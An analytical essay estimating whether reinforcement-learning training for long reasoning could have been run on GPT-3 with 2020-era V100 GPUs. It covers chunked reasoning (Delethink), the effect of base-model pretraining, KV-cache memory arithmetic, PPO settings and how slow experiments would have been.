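Aghajohari and colleagues compared Delethink with ordinary RL at the same total length of 24K tokens. Both runs started from the 1.5-billion-weight R1-Distill model and used eight H100s for 1,000 steps. Delethink matched or beat the ordinary run on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another mathematics contest. It also beat ordinary RL capped at 8K tokens by 5.5 percentage points, so the model benefited from the text beyond its first chunk.

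| Measure | Delethink | Ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per GPU | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| Time to generate a batch | 130 s | 170 s |
| Time for the update | 80 s | 70 s |
| Whole training step | 215 s | 248.5 s |

The update is slower because the trainer processes the carried-over tokens twice. The total saving is modest at 24K tokens but grows with length. For an average response of around 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it. They also trained the model for 150 more steps with a limit of 96K tokens, and it reached 49% on AIME 2024 with responses averaging 36,000 tokens.

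Staged caps also reduce the compute needed for training, but Aghajohari and colleagues cite the report on GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, which found that the caps lower final performance.

GPT-3's context window would have required smaller chunks. With chunks of 4K tokens, Delethink did slightly worse than with 8K. With 2K, it started from a much lower score and stayed behind throughout, though RL still raised its score above the starting model's. When Aghajohari and colleagues tried 2K chunks on R1-Distill models without further training, the models almost never finished within the total limit.

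Some tasks need more memory than the carried-over text provides. In a test with two larger reasoning models, chunking worked about as well as ordinary reasoning on 7 × 7 crosswords but worse on 14 × 14 ones, where the model has to keep track of many filled-in words. A related method, InftyThink, has the model summarise its reasoning so far and continue from the summary. *InftyThink+* (2026) adds RL.

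Delethink needs little more than a loop around an ordinary text generator, so a programmer could have written it in 2020. But it does not shorten the wait for a long response. Writing 24,576 tokens still takes that many decoding passes, although each pass reads a smaller cache. The experiments also began with a model that already imitated R1, which DeepSeek had trained with a long window, so they do not show that a base model could discover long reasoning in small chunks.

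### How much had the base models already learned?

The main objection to using these results as evidence about 2020 is that the base models date from 2023 to 2025. Their training data contained far more mathematics than GPT-3's and may have included other models' reasoning.

DeepSeek's early experiments show how much the base model matters. In its supplement, DeepSeek reports that a model with 7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion consistently failed to improve meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew, they repeated themselves and didn't use the extra text well. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights did improve, and DeepSeek recommends large base models for this kind of training. A longer context window would not have helped the two small models, because they already wrote more than they could use.

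Yet DeepSeek later succeeded with another model of 7 billion weights. It ran about 10,000 update steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and called the result Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's instruction-tuned version) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (DeepSeek's RL) | 22.3% | 18.1% |

This result is weaker evidence about short responses than Liu and colleagues' run, because DeepSeek reports the scores but not a length cap or the hardware. The comparison is also with a different version of the model, not with the base model before RL. The result does show that 7 billion weights can be enough, so size alone cannot explain the earlier failures. Specialised mathematics training is the most likely difference.

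Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model from Meta. They applied the same RL to the original model and to two versions with further pretraining, one on mathematical web pages and the other on such pages plus problems joined to their solutions.

| Pretraining | Average of five tests, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| + mathematical web pages | 6.0% | 14.8% |
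| + problems with solutions | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The last version scored lowest before RL and highest after it, so a base model's test score can be a poor guide to what RL will achieve. All three models have the same architecture and size, and their scores after RL differ threefold because of the data they were trained on before RL. This supports Brown's view that extra thinking helps only if the base model is capable enough, but it suggests that the right training data can provide some of that capability without a larger model.

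Base models may also have learned from other models' reasoning traces before RL. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also infers from the large amount of mathematics and code in the data that V3 had seen many reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues found that V3's responses sometimes included self-reflection before any RL. They also suspect that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on problems joined to their answers, because the Qwen2.5 models answer questions so readily without a template.

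DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B partly to avoid this problem. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so Qwen's model could not have learned from the published output of reasoning models. The AIME 2025 problems were also written after its release. But its training data could have included step-by-step solutions from ordinary language models such as GPT-4, which did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

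Of the models in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the first Mistral-7B, from 2023, is the closest to a GPT-3-era model. Before RL it solved 21.2% of the grade-school problems, almost the same as the 20.6% that OpenAI's fine-tuned 6-billion-weight GPT-3 solved in 2021. If every problem were equally hard, a group of eight responses at GPT-3's success rate would contain at least one right answer about 84% of the time. So GPT-3 could probably have received enough rewards on such problems for RL to begin, with solutions of at most 400 tokens.

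OpenAI's model still might not have risen to 75%, as Mistral-7B did. OpenAI had already fine-tuned its model to write complete solutions, whereas Mistral-7B still had the easier gains from learning to answer and stop. Mistral-7B's training data also probably included much more mathematics. A more direct test would repeat Zeng and colleagues' training on a base model whose data end before 2022, starting with grade-school problems.

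## A worked estimate: the same training on a 2020 stack

Even if GPT-3 could have earned enough rewards for RL to begin, a laboratory in 2020 would still have had to generate millions of responses. We can estimate how long that would have taken by applying the memory and bandwidth formulas to the GPUs of the time. The estimate covers only time and memory, not whether GPT-3 would have learned to reason.

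### The GPUs

The V100 figures come from Nvidia's December 2019 datasheet, the A100 figures from its 2021 datasheet, and the H100 figures from its product page.

| | V100 | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 40 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 900 | 1,555 | 2,039 | 3,350 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 125 | 312 | 312 | about 990 |

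Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes that half the model's weights are set to zero in a special pattern. The peak for an ordinary model is half that.

From the V100 to the H100, arithmetic became about eight times as fast, while bandwidth grew 3.7-fold and memory 2.5-fold. Pretraining benefits most from the faster arithmetic. Decoding benefits mainly from the smaller gain in bandwidth, although the extra memory also helps by making room for more responses at once.

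### What the estimate assumes

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 5.3 million in 650 rounds | R1-Zero |
| Average length | 5,000 tokens | guess, near the low end of the estimate for R1-Zero |
| Cap on length | 32,768 tokens throughout | R1-Zero's cap until step 8,200 |
| GPT-3's KV cache | 4.72 MB per token | its published shape |
| Context window | long enough for the cap | GPT-3 after further training, which nobody has tried |
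| Decoding speed | 40% of the bandwidth ceiling | measurements from 2022 |
| Speed of the update | 30% of peak arithmetic | guess |

The first two rows give a total of about 27 billion tokens.

### GPT-3 on sixteen V100s

GPT-3's weights take up about 350 GB in 16-bit format, according to Nvidia's guide to its FasterTransformer software. Servers with sixteen V100s existed by 2019, since Nvidia's datasheet reports tests on one. Those sixteen GPUs hold 512 GB, which leaves about 162 GB for the KV cache.

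A response of 32,768 tokens needs 155 GB. If the program reserves the full amount for every response, it can generate only one at a time.

Most responses are far shorter than the cap. A 5,000-token response starts with an empty cache and ends with 23.6 GB, so it holds 11.8 GB on average. If the program takes memory only as a response grows, and the responses start at different times, about 13 fit. For n responses, the time for one decoding step is then at least

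(350 + 11.8 · n) GB / (16 · 900) GB per second

| Memory for the cache | Responses at once | Time per step | Tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 27 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved up to the cap | 1 | 25 ms | 2.5 | 3.0 million |
| Taken as needed | 13 | 35 ms | 23 | 0.32 million |

Both rows describe the same chips and the same model. The ninefold difference comes from how the program manages memory.

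The second row is optimistic because it gives every response the average length. A few very long responses would occupy memory for much longer than the others. If the average live cache were twice as large, six responses would fit in memory and the run would need twice as many GPU-hours. The average length matters even more. At 12,000 tokens, the upper end of the range for R1-Zero, the run would need 1.9 million GPU-hours, six times as many, because the model would have to write more tokens and memory would hold only five responses.

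### How close real software comes to the ceiling

Pope and colleagues measured 36.9 milliseconds per token for PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights, in 16-bit format. If that run used 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips, reading the weights alone would have taken 14 milliseconds, so the software reached about 38% of the maximum possible speed. A version with 8-bit weights, which take half as long to read, did run on 64 chips. It took 28.5 milliseconds per token, or about 25% of its maximum speed.

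Expert engineers had put a lot of work into this software, making it about 1.4 times as fast as the simpler version they started with. That version would therefore have reached roughly 27% in 16-bit format. The FasterTransformer results in the same paper are harder to apply here because their highest figure, 46% of peak arithmetic, includes reading the prompt, which is more efficient than generating text.

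At 40% of the ceiling, the run on GPT-3 needs 7.4 million GPU-hours if memory is reserved in advance and 0.8 million if it is allocated as needed. A team's first attempt could easily be half as fast. In 2023, Microsoft's software ran up to nine times as fast as Hugging Face's, which suggests that ordinary research code could be slower still.

### On the cluster Microsoft built for OpenAI

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs and claimed it was one of the five most powerful publicly known machines. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It's Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI* reports that Microsoft took six months to design and deploy it.

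The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) notes that Microsoft did not disclose the supercomputer's full specifications. The GPUs were probably V100s, because the GPT-3 paper says OpenAI trained its models on V100s in part of a Microsoft cluster. If they were the smaller 16 GB version, one copy of GPT-3 would need 32 of them instead of 16, but throughput per GPU would stay the same.

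The cluster could hold 625 copies of GPT-3 on 32 GB cards. At 40% efficiency, the generation work would take 31 days if memory is reserved in advance and a little over three days if it is allocated as needed.

But the run could not finish in three days, because each round has to wait for its longest response. Even with sixteen V100s to itself, a 32,768-token response would take at least 16 minutes, and about 41 minutes at 40% efficiency. If each of the 650 rounds contained one response that long, the 41-minute waits would add up to 18 days.

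Assuming enough memory, about 1,800 V100s could finish the generation work in the same 18 days. The other 8,200 would not make it finish sooner, so OpenAI could have used them for something else.

### The update

The trainer does about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token it learns from, or eight if it saves memory by recomputing activations. At eight operations, training 175 billion weights on 27 billion tokens takes 3.7 × 10²² operations in total. Attention adds about 7% to that at the average length.

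To convert this into time, we need the share of a GPU's peak speed that training reaches. Nvidia's *GPT Results* reports 7,500 tokens a second for training a 175-billion-weight model on eight machines. If each machine had eight A100s, which would be consistent with that speed, training reached 39% of their peak. If V100s reach 30%, all the updates take 280,000 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on 10,000 GPUs.

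Pretraining GPT-3 on its 300 billion tokens would take about 13 days under the same assumptions. A laboratory that had pretrained GPT-3 could therefore also run the updates, provided the longest responses fit in memory.

A trainer that padded every response to 32,768 tokens would lose this advantage, because it would do more than six times the necessary work. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a trainer that avoids this by sorting the responses by length, dividing them among the GPUs and packing them into fixed-size chunks with little padding. This method does not require a recent GPU.

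Copying the new weights to the generators would not take long either. Each server in Microsoft's cluster had a network connection of 400 gigabits a second, so it could receive the 350 GB of weights in about seven seconds. Even if updating all the servers took ten times as long, 650 transfers would take about 13 hours.

Including the updates, the run takes about 32 days on 10,000 V100s with reserved memory, and at least 19 days with memory taken as needed. R1-Zero took just over eight days on 512 H800s. The run with reserved memory uses about 76 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, and the run with memory taken as needed uses about eleven times as many.

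### A model with 13 billion weights

The smaller GPT-3, with 13 billion weights, is easier to run because its weights fill only 26 GB of the 256 GB of memory on eight V100s. Its cache takes 0.82 MB per token. The table assumes the same 5.3 million responses, 40% efficiency, and memory reserved up to the cap. The average lengths for the two lower caps are guesses.

| Cap in tokens | Average length | Responses at once | GPU-hours, generation | GPU-hours, updates | Days on 512 V100s |
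|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 137 | 2,500 | 4,100 | 0.5 |
| 8,192 | 3,000 | 34 | 25,000 | 12,000 | 3 |
| 32,768 | 5,000 | 8 | 109,000 | 21,000 | 11 |

These figures also assume that the program refills places in the batch as responses finish, for example by stopping and regrouping the batch. With static batches, generation could take up to twice as long at the lowest cap and up to 6.6 times as long at the highest.

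A lab with 512 V100s could have trained this model with R1-Zero's first length cap in about the time DeepSeek took to train R1-Zero. With GPT-3's original 2,048-token context window, the run would have taken half a day on the same 512 GPUs, or about five weeks on a single server with eight V100s. Generation would be less than half of the work at that length.

Waiting for long responses also matters less here. A 32,768-token response would take about seven and a half minutes on eight V100s running nothing else, so 650 of them, one after another, would take 3.4 days. On 512 GPUs, there are enough other responses to generate during most of that time.

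Allocating memory as needed would make generation 2.3 times as fast at the highest cap but only 1.3 times as fast at the lowest. On the 175-billion-weight model, the speedup was more than ninefold, because the weights left so little memory free. vLLM's memory management therefore helps most when a large model barely fits on its GPUs.

### Changing one thing at a time

The next table again uses the model with 175 billion weights and 10,000 GPUs at 40% efficiency. Each row makes one change to the version with reserved memory. "Work" is the time needed to generate all the tokens if no GPU waits, and "waiting" is the time needed to generate the longest response in each round, added up over all rounds. Generation takes at least as long as the larger of the two.

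| Change | Responses at once | Work, days | Waiting, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 31 | 18 |
| Memory taken as needed | 13 | 3.3 | 18 |
| A100s with 40 GB | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| Multi-query attention | 96 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 2 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 32 V100s per copy instead of 16 | 4 | 8.5 | 9 |
| A100s with 80 GB | 6 | 2.7 | 8 |
| H100s, for comparison | 6 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens, average 3,000 | 4 | 4.9 | 4 |
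| Cap of 2,048 tokens, average 1,000 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Response length affects the run time most. Lowering the cap to 8,192 tokens shortens the run about as much as replacing all the V100s with H100s, and with a cap of 2,048 tokens, generation takes about a day.

If a laboratory has fewer GPUs, the work column matters more than the waiting column, and the ranking changes. Multi-query attention then comes first, cutting the work 96-fold, ahead of the lowest cap at 75-fold. The 80 GB A100 cuts it about twelvefold, and allocating memory as needed about ninefold. The 40 GB A100 cuts it by a factor of 1.7, because the 290 GB left after loading the weights cannot hold two full-length responses at once. Nvidia (2020) listed sixteen-GPU A100 servers in August of that year, but buying them would not have been enough to solve the problem.

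Shazeer proposed multi-query attention in 2019, but the figure for it assumes the cache layout that Pope and colleagues described in 2022. With the usual split by attention heads, the saving would disappear.

Using 32 V100s for each copy of the model requires no new invention and cuts the work by a factor of 3.6, because 32 GPUs store and read one set of weights instead of two, which leaves room for four full-length responses instead of two. But the GPUs would have to exchange data between servers in every layer, which could push efficiency below 40%. Storing the weights in 8 bits saves the same amount of work. Pope and colleagues report that this caused no noticeable loss of quality in PaLM, but it would increase the mismatch between the generator and a 16-bit trainer.

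By combining multi-query attention with a cap of 8,192 tokens, a laboratory could have finished generation on V100s in less than four days. Alternatively, it could have kept the cap at 32,768 and used partial rollouts, as Moonshot later did, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per round. That would have cut the waiting from 18 days to about five.

Hardware and software gains are hard to separate because each depends on the other. At the bandwidth ceiling, sixteen H100s with software that allocates memory as needed generate 83 times as many tokens as sixteen V100s with software that reserves it in advance. Upgrading the hardware first would give a 19-fold gain from hardware and then a 4.3-fold gain from software. Upgrading the software first would give 9.3-fold from software and then 8.9-fold from hardware. These ratios apply to a model that barely fits in memory, and software that came closer to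 the bandwidth ceiling would add a further gain.

### Could a team in 2020 have written the software?

Many of the parts existed in 2020. GPT-2's code had a KV cache, Megatron-LM split models across GPUs, and Shazeer had published multi-query attention. For its Dota player, OpenAI had built a system that generated experience on some machines and trained on others.

A generator for GPT-3 on V100s was clearly possible, because Nvidia wrote one, FasterTransformer 4.0. A copy of its guide gives the example of running GPT-3 on four servers of 16 GB V100s. Those servers have 512 GB of GPU memory in total, the same as the sixteen V100s in the estimate. Nvidia released that version in 2021, so a laboratory starting in 2020 would have had to write its own generator.

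Making the basic operations fast would not have needed rare expertise. When a model runs as many small GPU routines, starting each one takes about ten microseconds, according to *Making Transformer inference faster on GPUs*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum. Eight V100s read one layer of a 13-billion-weight model in about 90 microseconds, so if the layer uses more than nine routines, the GPUs may spend more time starting them than reading weights. According to the post, a few dozen open-source programs, including FasterTransformer, address this by merging the routines. FasterTransformer also reuses memory between layers and runs on V100s, according to Nvidia's *Data Science* page.

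The V100 could also have run an efficient attention routine for training. A group of threads can use up to 96 KB of on-chip memory on the V100 and 160 KB on the A100 (Nvidia, 2021). The earlier FlashAttention example used 100 KB, so its tiles would need to be only slightly smaller on a V100. Nvidia's slides also show nine scientific programs running 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast on the A100, close to the 1.7-fold gain in bandwidth, so the A100 did not make a different class of computation possible for ordinary programs.

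Scheduling would have taken more work. Zhang and colleagues report that their system cut idle GPU time during generation from 74% to under 6%. It gives the generator more problems than it can handle at once, stops when enough responses are complete, and trains on the short ones first. In its stricter mode, the system discards unfinished responses and restarts those problems with the new weights. In the other mode, it keeps the unfinished text and each token's original probability so that the trainer can correct for the older weights. These rules don't require new hardware, but the system runs on SGLang, a modern serving engine, and a team in 2020 would have had to build an equivalent.

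AlphaCode suggests that demand for long responses could have produced the tools sooner. DeepMind needed a million programs per problem, so it redesigned the model to generate them quickly. Public serving created a similar demand for Orca and vLLM. A first generator for RL could have been simpler than either, because RL generation is easier to schedule.

The demand argument is weaker for ideas than for engineering. People had wanted longer context windows for years, and stretching a model's position numbers takes few lines of code, yet no one published a method for doing it in language models until 2023. Money and urgency can help a team build a cluster or a generator faster, but they can't guarantee that someone thinks of the right trick. A team could have done without this method by starting with short responses or pretraining a new model with a longer window.

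### Looking for a recipe with slow experiments

The estimate so far describes a single run by a team that already knows the right settings, which nobody knew in 2020. Brown told Latent Space that researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but often have to see one result before they can choose the next experiment. He was talking about future models that think for hours or weeks, and he called this delay the strongest case for long timelines. The same argument applies to slow training runs.

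| Run | GPUs | Days per run | Consecutive runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, cap of 2,048 tokens | 512 V100s | 0.5 | about 700 |
| 13B, cap of 32,768 tokens | 512 V100s | 11 | about 35 |
| 175B, cap of 32,768 tokens, memory taken as needed | 10,000 V100s | 19 | about 19 |

Suppose a team had to make five choices, each with one option that worked and one that ruined the run, and only the right combination showed any progress. The team would need up to 32 runs. All 32 would take about two and a half weeks with the short responses, nearly a year with the 13-billion-weight model at the high cap, and 20 months with the largest model. Real experiments give earlier clues, so a team could stop failing runs early, but even if it stopped most of them halfway, the two longer searches would still take months.

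One such choice is a setting in PPO, the RL algorithm a team would have used in 2020. PPO estimates how much each token contributed to the reward, and a number called λ controls how far back a reward reaches directly. For a token k places before the end, the direct share of the final reward is

λᵏ

Most open-source versions of PPO set λ to 0.95. With that setting, the first token in a 24-token continuation like those OpenAI trained on in 2019 gets about 30% of the reward directly, while a token 200 places before the end gets 0.004%. The rest has to come through the predictions of PPO's second model, which estimates the reward from the partial response. DeepSeek explains in its supplement that this estimate is difficult for long reasoning because the model being trained to reason may later revise or contradict what it has written. DeepSeek's version of PPO came close to GRPO only after the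 company set λ to 1.

PPO for language models also usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at each token for drifting away from the original model. If the penalty averages 0.0002 per token, a 48-token summary loses about 0.01, while a 5,000-token solution loses 1.0, which equals the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek warns that this penalty can keep responses from getting longer. GRPO handles the drift in a separate term, and DeepSeek also updated the comparison model periodically because the trained model moved so far from it.

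A team could therefore have taken settings that worked well for summaries, applied them to reasoning, and seen no growth in response length. The team might naturally have concluded that the model could not reason or that longer responses did not help. Faster generation would have let the team test more alternatives, but they would still have had to work out which setting was wrong.

Small experiments would have helped with some of these choices and misled the team about others. A run with short responses can show whether the reward and the code work, but not whether λ is too low for 5,000 tokens. Results from small models can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved abruptly at the start of mathematics training and then stopped improving, possibly because it had only learned the required answer format, while Qwen2.5-32B kept improving. A team that tested only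 the smaller model might have given up when a slower run with more compute would have succeeded.

Researchers also had to recognise that the result mattered. Brown told Latent Space that many researchers at OpenAI saw RL and reasoning mainly as a way to learn more from limited data, rather than as a reason to let models think for longer. One colleague left after OpenAI had found the new method but before it announced o1, and later told him they had not thought the models were very important. The podcast's notes also mention an unconfirmed project called GPT-Zero, in which Sutskever is supposed to have explored using extra computation at answering time in 2021. If the project existed, at least one laboratory was exploring this idea before FlashAttention and vLLM, and slow experiments could have been one of several reasons why a convincing result took until 2023.
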